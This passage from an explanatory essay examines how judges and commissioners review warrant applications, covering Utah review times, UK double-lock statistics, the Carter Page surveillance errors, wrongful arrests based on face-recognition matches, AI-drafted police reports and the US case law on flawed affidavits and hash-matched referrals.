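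The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it. The coefficient was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was no higher for the facts alone. Some of this may be noise, because the researchers excluded only reviews longer than 60 hours, which presumably left in documents that judges opened and forgot until the next day. When the researchers controlled for the judge, the district and the type of case, every 600 extra words added about a minute, but that is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for particular words.

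### What the judges approved

Speed matters less if the decisions are sound, so the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. Most seemed justified, but several did not. One allowed police to take DNA from two people after officers found a stolen gun under a car seat, but the affidavit contained no explanation of what the DNA would show. Another, in a child abuse image investigation, allowed a search of everyone living at an address, although the evidence concerned one internet subscriber.

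They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge had spent 46 seconds on nearly 2,700 words of detailed justification for entering a home at night without knocking. Another had spent 39 seconds on an application to search a phone. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the judge copied the entries into the warrant, which authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but did not identify the owner. The mistake probably did no harm, but on its face the warrant covered any phone that fitted the description.

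These examples prove that some defective applications are approved, but they don't provide an error rate, because the authors report no count of defective warrants in either sample and no independent panel checked their judgements. The researchers also could not read the refused applications, because the state had not kept them. De Figueiredo and colleagues inferred from duty rotas which judge had probably refused each one, but in two of the eight districts the rotas were too irregular to use. No one knows how long a proper review should take, either.

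A Utah judge on warrant duty may also be handling bail decisions, protective orders and arrest warrants, often at night. Utah has fewer judges per person than most states, so its judges may be under more pressure than others. However, the 1985 study found similar review speeds in proceedings that researchers watched in person, when judges might have been expected to take more care. Brief review therefore did not begin with electronic forms or AI.

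### The double lock in numbers

Britain gives its most intrusive warrants more attention. Under the double lock, a Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's or chief officer's decision. But the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review, the procedure in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, so they do not decide the matter afresh.

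Under the most lenient form of judicial review, a court checks only whether a reasonable minister could have reached the decision. Courts look more closely when a decision interferes with a fundamental right such as privacy, and the Act requires commissioners to take enough care to meet the privacy duties it imposes. A commissioner may still properly approve a warrant that he or she would not have issued. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide.

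Commissioners rarely refuse applications. IPCO reports 363,656 warrants and authorisations across all powers in 2024, but about 95% were for communications data, such as who called whom and when, and these do not normally go through the double lock. Commissioners considered roughly 7,200 applications that they could refuse, and they refused 13, or about one in 550. Eight of the 13 were for hacking into a suspect's devices. Commissioners asked for more information in another 93 cases and approved most of those once the applicant had answered or revised the request.

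Commissioners have more time than a Utah judge, though less than they used to. In October 2024 IPCO cut their number from 15 to 13 and each one's yearly commitment from 90 days to 80, reducing their combined total from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO expected this not to affect its authorisations service. Spread over 1,040 days, the 2024 caseload comes to about seven applications for each day a commissioner works, or ten counting 3,265 extra reviews of requests for data under an agreement with the United States.

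In a seven-hour day, that would allow about 40 minutes for each application if commissioners did nothing else. They also help with inspections, so this figure is an upper limit on the average reading time, and some applications are far more complicated than others. Only a record like Utah's could show how long commissioners actually spend reading.

IPCO's budget is also getting tighter. It spent £15.3 million in 2024/25 and received £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than its previous allocation. Its allocation for staff pay has not risen since 2017, although Parliament and ministers have given it several new duties since then.

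### Many signatures, one incomplete file

A signer can read every word of an application and still approve a bad one. This can happen in American foreign intelligence surveillance, where many people handle each application before it reaches a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court sits in secret and usually hears only from the government.

An FBI agent gathers the facts, and a Justice Department lawyer uses them to write a surveillance application. The agent and a supervisor must then check each factual statement against a set of supporting documents, called the Woods file after the FBI lawyer who devised the procedure. An agent, usually at headquarters, swears to the application. The FBI director or another senior official certifies that the surveillance seeks foreign intelligence that ordinary methods could not reasonably obtain. The attorney general or one of a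 few senior deputies approves the application. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power.

All these people signed in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court authorised surveillance of Page in October 2016 and renewed it three times, with a different judge signing each order. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

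Some of the omissions would have changed how a judge read the rest of the applications. The applications cited Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as evidence against him, but did not disclose that another US agency had approved him as an "operational contact" and that he had told it about some of those contacts. They also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account cast doubt on the reports, but the two later renewals did not disclose the inconsistencies. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to describe Page as "not a source". The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

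Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents who prepared the applications meant to mislead, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis. Rod Rosenstein, who had approved the final renewal as deputy attorney general, told a Senate committee in 2020 that he would not have signed it if he had known about the problems.

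Inattention does not explain this case well. Senior officials knew that it was politically sensitive, and a Justice Department lawyer pressed the FBI about who was paying for Steele's work, which led to a long footnote in the first application. But the lawyer could ask only about problems he had reason to suspect, and a reader could not have learned from the text about Page's dealings with the other agency. Each additional signer read the same selection of facts and could assume that someone earlier had checked it.

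The Inspector General then examined 29 other applications, from eight FBI field offices, to find out whether the Page case was unusual. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the Woods file for four of them, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, averaging about 20 per application. His full audit in 2021 counted more than 400 failures to follow the checking procedure. The Justice Department told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications, but judged only four material.

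Those figures suggest that careless checking was common but seldom affected the outcome. However, the initial review compared the applications with their files and did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, which were the most serious problem in Page's case. This kind of check can establish that each sentence has support, but it can't reveal omissions. The same limit would apply to a program that checked a draft only against the documents its author had chosen.

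### Do high approval rates show careful filtering?

Judges and police officers offered de Figueiredo and colleagues a reasonable explanation for Utah's high approval rate. Officers learn what judges require, and in some districts prosecutors often read an affidavit before a judge does. Probable cause is also a fairly low standard. If colleagues have already stopped the weak applications, a judge should approve nearly all the rest. The researchers accept that this may explain much of the result, but they think hurried judges also miss some defective applications.

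A count of refusals can be misleading. In Britain, the IPCO staff who decide applications for communications data rejected only 65 in 2024, or about one in 5,000 decisions. But they returned 29,129 for more work, about one in eleven, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. The American surveillance court also almost never refused an application outright. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, defended its record in 2013, telling senators that questions or action by the court had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months.

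Filtering by officers also depends on scrutiny by judges, since officers prepare affidavits carefully partly because they expect a judge to read them. If judges stopped reading, officers might remain careful out of habit at first but later submit weaker applications. The approval rate could stay at 98% throughout, so it doesn't show whether officers are filtering out weak applications or judges are approving them without reading closely.

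Differences between judges are more informative. In Utah some judges approved nearly every application while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Prosecutors and supervisors filter applications before any judge sees them, so filtering alone can't explain such a large gap between judges on the same rota. Chance and differences in caseload could account for some of it. Police also told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they did this mainly with weak cases, the lenient judges received weaker applications than their colleagues did, and the real difference in standards is larger than the approval rates suggest.

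Better records would make it easier to tell how closely judges read applications. Courts could keep every refused, returned and withdrawn draft, which Utah's system deletes within weeks or months, and prosecutors could count the applications they stop. A second judge could then reread a random mix of approved and refused applications without knowing the first judge's decisions. If the second judge rejected many that the first had approved, the earlier filtering of weak applications would be a poor defence of those approvals. Careful judges can differ about probable cause, so disagreement alone would not prove inattention, but it would be more worrying if it were concentrated among the fastest approvals.

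A more direct test of attention would be to plant defective applications among the real ones, with the court's agreement and safeguards to prevent any search based on them. A judge who approved an affidavit that named the wrong house would have failed the test, however good the other applications were that day. De Figueiredo and colleagues propose a gentler version, in which a judge occasionally reviews a colleague's decisions during an hour of live work.

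Researchers could also compare review times with the results of searches. If searches approved in under a minute found the listed items as often as searches that judges had considered for ten, quick reading would look less harmful, though a productive search can still be unlawful. Judges seldom learn what their warrants produced. They learn little from court challenges, since an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states found that defendants asked to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Judges may not know how quickly they review warrants, either. The Utah judges who spoke to the researchers were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

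### When applications become easier to write

Some weak applications never reach a judge because officers decide they aren't worth the time to write. Tools that make writing easier remove part of this deterrent. Utah officers submitted about 27 applications a day in 2017 and 37 in 2019. Researchers suspect that the state's online system contributed to the increase by making applications quicker and easier, although officers also had more digital evidence to seek. In Britain, applications to IPCO and its predecessor for communications data rose from 226,383 in 2020 to 329,098 in 2024. Authorities also marked a growing number as priority cases, a category meant only for urgent operational needs.

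Automated drafting lets officers write applications faster without giving signers more time to read them. If applications doubled and a court's judges had no more time for them, a three-minute review would have to shrink to 90 seconds or the queue would grow. IPCO has said that further budget cuts might lead it to allow itself more time to answer requests for communications data. That would protect reading time but slow police investigations. It has also said that it might inspect authorities less often or less thoroughly, which would make inspectors less likely to catch what the first reader missed.

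Better drafting could also hide the signs that make a reader suspicious. Affidavits in the Utah samples had missing addresses, muddled sentences and entries in the wrong boxes, and British staff often return applications because of inaccuracies or mistakes in dates and times. Software can correct many of these faults, which helps when the case is sound. But it could also have written a fluent explanation for the DNA swabs in the stolen-gun case without any new evidence. If first-time approvals rose after a police force adopted a drafting tool, the cause could be stronger applications or just better writing in weak ones.

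## What happens when AI supplies the grounds for a warrant?

AI can supply the grounds for a warrant in two ways. An officer may present a machine's output, such as a face match, as a fact about the suspect. Or a language model may write the account of what happened, which the officer then swears is true.

In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an affidavit is truthful if its contents are "believed or appropriately accepted by the affiant as true", the affiant being the person who swears to it. The Court acknowledged that police often work from hearsay and tips, some of which will turn out to be wrong, so an officer's oath does not guarantee that every fact in the affidavit is correct.

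An officer who swears to a facial recognition match vouches that the search produced the suspect's name and that relying on it is reasonable. The officer usually can't explain how the program compared the faces, and the judge may never see the image police searched with or the other candidates the program returned. An officer who swears to an AI-written narrative vouches for every sentence in it, but the judge can't tell which sentences the officer wrote.

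### A face match offered as a fact

A face recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Investigators submit a *probe image*, often a still from a security camera, and the program returns photographs from a database in order of similarity. Unless the agency sets a minimum score, the program returns candidates even when the right person isn't in the database.

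The best face recognition programs now make few mistakes with clear photographs, but even rare errors add up in a search of a large database. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search of 20 million photographs would wrongly match about 20 innocent people, all of whom would look rather like the suspect.

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A loss-prevention contractor watched the security video and gave police a copy. Five months later an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a poor-quality still from the video through a face recognition system. The ninth photograph in the results was from Robert Williams's expired driving licence.

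A detective put that photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to the contractor. She had seen the thief only on video, but she picked Williams. The detective then applied for an arrest warrant, citing the match and the identification. According to Williams's lawsuit, the detective did not explain how poor the still was or that the contractor had not been in the shop. A magistrate signed the warrant. In January 2020 police arrested Williams on his front lawn while his family watched, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

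The magistrate's second piece of evidence added very little to the first. The software had searched a huge collection for a face like the one in the video, so a person who compared the same two faces was likely to see the resemblance too. In a brief for another Detroit plaintiff, the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, argued that police can't treat a search result as a positive identification. It separately challenged witness identifications that rest solely on a search result.

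Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules for its police. They may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They must first have independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit cases back to 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. The agreement binds only Detroit, and a federal court can enforce it for four years.

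Officers elsewhere have described matches in misleading terms. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, a column on challenging hidden uses of AI, Resch recounts the 2019 arrest of Nijeer Parks over an incident at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, a town Parks says he has never visited. In the warrant applications, officers called the search result a "high profile comparison". The ACLU's New Jersey branch considers that phrase essentially invented, but a judge who had never used the software could easily have taken it for a technical rating.

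### From Fargo to Tennessee

The arrest of Angela Lipps is one of the best-documented recent cases. In April and May 2025, a woman used forged identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police searched for her with Clearview AI, a program that compares faces with photographs collected from the internet. The program matched her to Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps alleges that a Fargo detective obtained an arrest warrant with no other evidence against her. She had never been to North Dakota, and no witness from the banks had identified her.

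US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, and prosecutors dismissed all eight felony charges on 24 December. By then she had lost her home and her car. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which summarises a Fox News report, adds details from the lawsuit. Police had searched with the photograph on a forged card instead of a still from the security footage. Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked. Police in West Fargo had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

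That last allegation, if true, is the most telling, because two neighbouring forces had the same result and only one took it to a judge. Lipps also alleges that Fargo police presented the match as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had verified it. In March 2026 the city acknowledged errors in the investigation, but CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition software, reports that police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

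In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A state-wide facial recognition system listed Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match to grainy footage. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that Dillon alleges an officer treated the result as almost certain and left important evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. The officer also allegedly never considered that the suspect was said to be a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone living that far away.

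A match can lead an officer to treat contrary evidence as suspicious. In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on its property. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. The responding officer, Richard Jager, phoned a sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager replied that he suspected a conspiracy with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needed corroboration and this one had none.

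Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face matches. The true number could be higher, because people who never learn that software picked them out can't report it. The figure also isn't an error rate, because nobody has counted how many matches led police to the right person.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a federal judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith made the ruling on 6 November 2026, when he refused to dismiss Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the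 detective. The ruling settles the law for that case but doesn't establish what the detective did, because a judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

### A narrative that software wrote

Draft One and similar tools transcribe the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer then fills in missing facts, edits the text and signs it. The microphone doesn't pick up a smell, a nod or the colour of someone's eyes, so the officer has to mention these aloud at the scene or add them later. The model also interprets ambiguous remarks and selects what to include when it reduces, say, 40 minutes of talk to three paragraphs.

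Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that AI-assisted reports could change the basis on which courts find suspicion. A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to choose charges, judges to decide whether to keep someone in jail, and lawyers to negotiate pleas. The legal standards assume that an officer noticed certain facts and described them. If a model writes the description, Ferguson argues, "generative suspicion" begins to replace suspicion based on an officer's own account. He expects the effect to be strongest in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where police investigate little beyond the report and grand juries play a small part.

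Ferguson is concerned that a model may fill gaps, both in the facts and in what the law requires. In a drink-driving case, for instance, it might describe the driver as unsteady because such reports usually do. An officer who reads that sentence an hour later may accept it as a memory. Ferguson also contrasts a narrow view of the police report, as a tool for processing a case, with a broader view of it as a way to hold police accountable. Having to write down the reason for a stop can reveal that it is weak, which is less likely to happen if the officer only edits the model's draft.

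Human reports are a fairly low standard for comparison, because officers forget things, write hours after the event and reuse stock phrases. A draft based on a recording may well be more accurate than an officer's memory of what people said. A reviewer can also check the draft against the recording, which is impossible with memory, but this helps only if someone does it.

AI drafting makes it harder to find out afterwards who wrote what. In September 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept narratives produced with AI assistance. Resch quotes one of their reasons, that the AI tool Draft One "does not keep a draft of what it produces" or of what the officer changed. If an officer later testified that a false sentence was the software's mistake, neither side could prove whether that was true. A few states have since passed laws on AI-written reports,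 and California now requires police to keep the first draft.

Copying from a colleague can cause the same problem. A judge in Spokane, Washington, excluded a drunk-driving suspect's blood test results because the deputy who applied for the warrant had pasted in another deputy's words without saying so. Inlander's *Spokane deputy copy and pasted in search warrant* reports that she found he had falsely claimed to observe things he did not see. The suspect had allegedly driven at over 100 mph in a 35 mph zone. The other deputy's observations may all have been accurate, but the applicant's false claim to have made them himself was enough for the evidence to be excluded.

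### Two orders in Maricopa County

In November 2026, reporters in Phoenix, Arizona, publicised two orders in which Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of Maricopa County questioned AI-drafted narratives. Neither case involved a warrant. After an arrest without a warrant, a judicial officer must promptly decide whether there was probable cause to keep holding the person, normally from the police officer's written statement.

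A state trooper had arrested a driver on 29 October for allegedly driving drunk at over 100 mph on Interstate 10. The trooper's narrative described the smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of impairment in an eye-movement test. It ended with a notice that the report "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI", a drafting tool, and that all facts came solely from the officer's account. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* quotes Fenzel explaining that the officer's original account was not attached. He could not tell whether the trooper or the software had written the allegations, so he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and released the driver.

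The judge did not rule that the facts were false, that courts must reject AI-drafted reports or that the prosecution was over. Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, report that he expressly allowed the case to proceed. Prosecutors charged the driver, who then missed his arraignment on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*.

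The other case began on the day of that missed hearing, when police in Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute. Relatives alleged that she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. Fenzel found no probable cause for felony assault because the narrative contained too little to show that the alleged victim reasonably feared immediate injury. It recorded that the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the person. AI was not the reason for this finding. He did find probable cause for disorderly conduct and criminal damage, and AI affected only the weight he gave the evidence.

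The Gilbert narrative is also slight evidence against Ferguson's concern about gap-filling. A model that supplied whatever a charge required would be unlikely to record that the suspect stayed where she was. But, as Fenzel objected, nobody outside the police can know whether the software or the officer wrote that line.

His objection has force because a judge assessing probable cause is partly assessing a witness, and the trooper's notice cast doubt on who the witness was. The argument against him is that the trooper adopted every sentence of the report by signing it. Judges routinely accept affidavits that lawyers drafted, including the Justice Department's surveillance applications. State police policy also requires troopers to compare each draft with body-camera footage before submitting it. The trooper's signature probably should have been enough, unless something in the text suggested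 that nobody had checked it. Other judges are free to ignore the orders, and Gilbert police told ABC15 that they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had made similar findings.

The county's prosecutors had already drafted a notice for officers to use, while admitting that they did not know for certain what judges wanted. The notice states that AI was "solely" a writing aid for things like grammar and organisation, and that the officer supplied all the facts. This seems unlikely to satisfy Fenzel, since the trooper's notice gave much the same assurance. The statement could also be false, because a tool that writes the first draft from a recording does more than help with grammar. An officer who used one would be adding a doubtful statement to the report in order to defend it. Attaching the transcript and the unedited draft would answer the commissioner's question better than any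 wording of the notice.

### When the affidavit turns out to be wrong

American law on mistaken warrants developed in cases about police officers who lied or cut corners. In *Franks*, Delaware police swore that two people had told them what clothes a rape suspect usually wore. The suspect wanted to call both people to testify that those officers had never interviewed them. The state courts refused to let him challenge a sworn affidavit at all, and the Supreme Court reversed.

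The defendant must first make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. If the affidavit would have failed without the false statement, the court holds a hearing. A defendant who proves the claim there can have the warrant declared void and the evidence excluded. The Court limited the inquiry to the honesty of the officer who swore the affidavit, not that of private informants. A software company's product looks more like an informant than an officer, so a false output alone would not help a defendant.

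*United States v. Leon* (1984) protects the prosecution further. Police in Burbank, California, found drugs while searching under a warrant that a court later held lacked probable cause. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the drugs because the officers had reasonably relied on a judge's decision. It reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that there is no misconduct to deter when officers reasonably rely on a judge. Prosecutors lose this protection if the officer misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, if the judge abandoned a neutral role, or if no reasonable officer could have believed that the affidavit showed probable cause or that the warrant was valid.

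Williams and Lipps could gain nothing from these rules, since police never found evidence against them for a court to exclude. Innocent people generally have to sue for damages, and officers then claim *qualified immunity*, which protects officials unless they broke clearly established law. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a Rhode Island trooper obtained arrest warrants for a couple based on an intercepted phone call about a party. He argued that a judge's signature should protect him completely. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that a magistrate "working under docket pressures" may fail to do the job properly. An officer is liable if any reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the application failed to establish probable cause.

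The Court moved partway back towards protecting officers in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012). A man had fired a sawn-off shotgun at his girlfriend, and a Los Angeles detective obtained a warrant to search his foster mother's house for all guns and any evidence of gang membership. The warrant was arguably far too broad, but a majority granted the detective immunity. They gave weight to the magistrate's approval and to the fact that a supervisor and a prosecutor had reviewed the application beforehand.

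Together, these decisions reward a department for collecting approvals. That makes sense if each reviewer sees the evidence, but the reviewers in the Carter Page surveillance case mostly read the same incomplete file. An officer who presents a face match as an identification could point to approvals from a sergeant, a prosecutor and a judge, even if none of them saw the probe image. Courts could limit *Messerschmidt* by giving weight to an approval only if the reviewer knew the material facts. Judge Meredith's refusal of immunity, at least for now, suggests that officers can still be liable under *Malley* when a match is the only evidence.

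Rules that depend on whether a person was dishonest or reckless are hard to apply to software mistakes. If a drafting tool invents a sentence and an officer misses it, the officer has probably been negligent, and the evidence remains admissible. The Supreme Court took that approach in *Herring v. United States* (2009), where an Alabama county's database wrongly showed an active arrest warrant. It refused to exclude the drugs and gun that officers found, because the error was isolated negligence, but suggested that recklessness in maintaining such a system could justify exclusion. The same argument could be made against a police force that kept using a drafting tool after discovering that it regularly invented observations.

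### Is the role of AI a material omission?

*Franks* concerned false statements, but many lower courts also apply it to facts that an officer deliberately or recklessly left out. The judge removes what was false from the affidavit, adds what was missing, and treats the omission as *material* if the corrected version no longer shows probable cause.

When a face match is the only link between a suspect and a crime, omitting it from the warrant application is very likely to be material. Suppose an officer writes only that investigators "identified" a suspect. The corrected version would disclose that a program had placed the suspect's old photograph ninth in a list, that the probe image was dim and that nobody had found other evidence. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not merely ratify "the bare conclusions of others", and an unexplained match is that kind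 of conclusion. The Law Enforcement Action Partnership, a group of police, prosecutors and judges who campaign for reform, quotes the passage in a 2026 brief.

The answer changes if the match led police to independent evidence. If they had found pawnshop records showing that Williams sold the missing watches, a magistrate who learned about the face search would still have had grounds to find probable cause. A defence lawyer might object that the match influenced how officers interpreted later evidence. That objection could matter if the evidence came from an ambiguous witness, but it would matter much less if the evidence were a serial number.

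A photo line-up falls between these cases. An affidavit looks strong if it mentions only the witness's choice, and weaker if it also discloses how the suspect entered the line-up. How much weaker depends on the witness. Someone who spoke to the robber for ten minutes may remember details that the software never had, while the contractor in the Williams case had seen only the video.

Resch compares an algorithm to an informant, whose basis of knowledge, reliability and corroboration a judge would expect to hear about. He is most persuasive about officers who present a program's output as something they saw. In a Washington murder case, *State v. Puloka*, the defence offered AI-enhanced video, which the court excluded after expert evidence that the tool had added about 16 times as many pixels and created false detail. If police used such a tool to make a smeared number plate readable, an officer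 who swore to having "observed" the number would have made a false statement as well as omitting the tool's use.

In a Cleveland murder case, police gave footage of a man they suspected to analysts, who used Clearview AI to find a name, Qeyeon Tolbert. Officers then obtained a warrant to search a home and found a gun, but the affidavit did not mention the software. A trial judge excluded the evidence in January 2025. Prosecutors appealed, and the case was before an Ohio appeals court in April 2026, when the NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief. The trial judge's ruling is therefore a weak precedent for now.

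It is harder to show that an officer had to disclose the use of a drafting tool. If every sentence is true and the officer checked it, adding a note about the software would not remove any facts, and there would still be probable cause. By that test, most undisclosed drafting would be immaterial. Fenzel's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because he treated authorship as something he needed to know before he could weigh any of the facts. But he was not applying *Franks*, and a court applying it would probably look for a specific false sentence.

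The defendant would then have to prove recklessness. Many courts ask whether the officer seriously doubted the statement or had obvious reasons to. An officer who never compared the draft with the recording may have had no doubts because he didn't look. If courts call that mere negligence, an officer who checks and notices a problem takes on more legal risk than one who signs without checking. Courts could avoid this by treating an officer as reckless if he skips a check that departmental policy requires, at least when he knows that the tool makes mistakes.

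Ellen Brandt would face both difficulties. Correcting the phrase "a known procurement agent" and adding the four other men with similar names would leave little in the affidavit except a payment for machinery parts. A judge should refuse a warrant on that basis, so the omission was material. But the agent believed what he swore to and had never heard of the four other men, and a court would probably call his failure to check careless. The search produced no evidence to exclude, and a suit for damages against a federal agent would probably fail, so Brandt could have no remedy even after proving the affidavit wrong.

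### Swearing to what somebody else saw

The agent in Brandt's case swore to facts he knew only from an analyst's notes. American law has permitted this since *Jones v. United States* (1960), in which the Supreme Court held that an affidavit may rely on hearsay if the judge has a substantial basis for believing it. Without that rule, an officer could not easily offer a machine's output as evidence for a warrant.

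Michael Mendenhall, who runs a staffing agency from a townhouse in Denver, has asked the Court to overrule *Jones*. In March 2023 a man called 911 and said that Mendenhall had threatened him with a baseball bat. Reason's *Denver Case Highlights the Potentially Deadly Hazards of Police Raids* reports that a detective obtained a warrant to search the townhouse by repeating another officer's account of what the caller said. Mendenhall sued the city and lost in the federal appeals court in January 2026. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (No. 25-1205, 2026), he argues that a witness with first-hand knowledge must swear an oath before a court can issue a warrant.

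The Law Enforcement Action Partnership supports him. It argues that courts required first-hand testimony until *Jones*, and that a judge can't question an absent witness about motives or mistakes. Second-hand evidence also makes lying easier. In Louisville, the detective who obtained the warrant for the raid that killed Breonna Taylor falsely claimed that a postal inspector had told him about packages going to her flat. In Houston, an officer invented an informant, and two people died in the raid that followed. Electronic applications, which 24 states allowed by 2023, make questions even rarer because the officer and judge may never speak.

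A first-hand rule would have drawbacks. A complicated investigation may draw on a bank clerk, a laboratory analyst and officers in three cities, and a judge would need an oath from each of them. Frightened witnesses might refuse to give one. And the rule would not stop a determined liar, since an officer who invents an informant can also lie about what he saw himself.

Denver opposed the petition, and the justices were due to discuss it in private on 28 September 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *Michael Mendenhall, Petitioner v. City and County of Denver, Colorado* (2026). The Court's *Order List* (2026) of 13 October does not include the petition among the cases the Court agreed to hear or in its general list of refusals. *Jones* remains the law unless the Court overrules it, and a refusal to hear the case would not mean that the Court approves of the rule.

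If Mendenhall won, an officer could no longer simply report that software had matched a face, because a program can't swear an oath. An examiner would have to compare the photographs and swear to that comparison, and a judge could ask how good the probe image was. But a trooper who used a drafting tool could still sign a machine-written account as he does now, because he was at the roadside and has first-hand knowledge of what happened there.

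## What weight does a referral carry when software produced it?

Unlike an officer applying for a warrant, someone who sends a referral usually doesn't have to swear to anything, and the authority that receives it may lawfully ignore it, so a weak referral is easy to send. A bank with doubts about a customer, or a platform unsure about a photograph, can pass the matter on and expect an investigator to resolve it.

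The same report looks to the investigator like the conclusion of someone better informed, since the bank knows the customer and the platform holds the account. Checking it may require records she can't get without a warrant, and if she ignores a report that turns out to be right, someone may be badly hurt. So the sender relies on the investigator to check, while she assumes the sender already has. When people wrote every referral, at least one person had normally looked at the case, but software can now produce the same document without anyone having done so.

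### Reports that nobody opened

Federal law requires American online platforms to report any images of child sexual abuse they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearing house that passes reports to police. The law doesn't require platforms to search for these images, but many do, using *hash matching*. Software reduces each file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which is the same for identical files. It then compares the hash with those of files that an employee has already viewed and classified.

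The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) describes a case that passed through several organisations before anyone looked at the evidence. In October 2020 Google's software flagged videos in Stephen Johnson's online storage and sent 19 reports to the clearing house. Computers there ran preliminary checks and forwarded the reports to a regional task force, which referred the case to police in Washington. Nobody at Google or the clearing house had opened any of the files, which numbered about 220, when Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four of them that December.

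Sullivan had no warrant, and whether he needed one depends on what Google had already done. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they learn nothing significant beyond what the private party had already learned. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), where FedEx employees had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder before a federal agent looked inside. Courts disagree about whether the rule covers hash matching, where an employee has viewed a copy of the file, but at another time and usually in another customer's account.

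In an early case, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at the clearing house opened the email and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that the clearing house counted as a government body or its agent, and that opening the other attachments went beyond what AOL had done. The court didn't decide whether the analyst could have opened the matching image alone.

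Federal appeals courts, each covering a different region, have since split three to three on that question. In *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020), two courts held that police could open an exact match because they were only confirming what the company already knew. The Eleventh Circuit reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). The officer in that case understood from Google's report that an employee had once viewed and classified an identical image, so opening the file revealed nothing new of importance.

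In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit took the opposite view. Google had given police only a category for each of Wilson's attachments. An officer opened them, then described them in detail when applying for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home, so he had evidently learned more than Google had told police. The Second Circuit also held, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), that a match alone doesn't let police look at a file without a warrant.

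| Case | Did police or the clearing house need a warrant? | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
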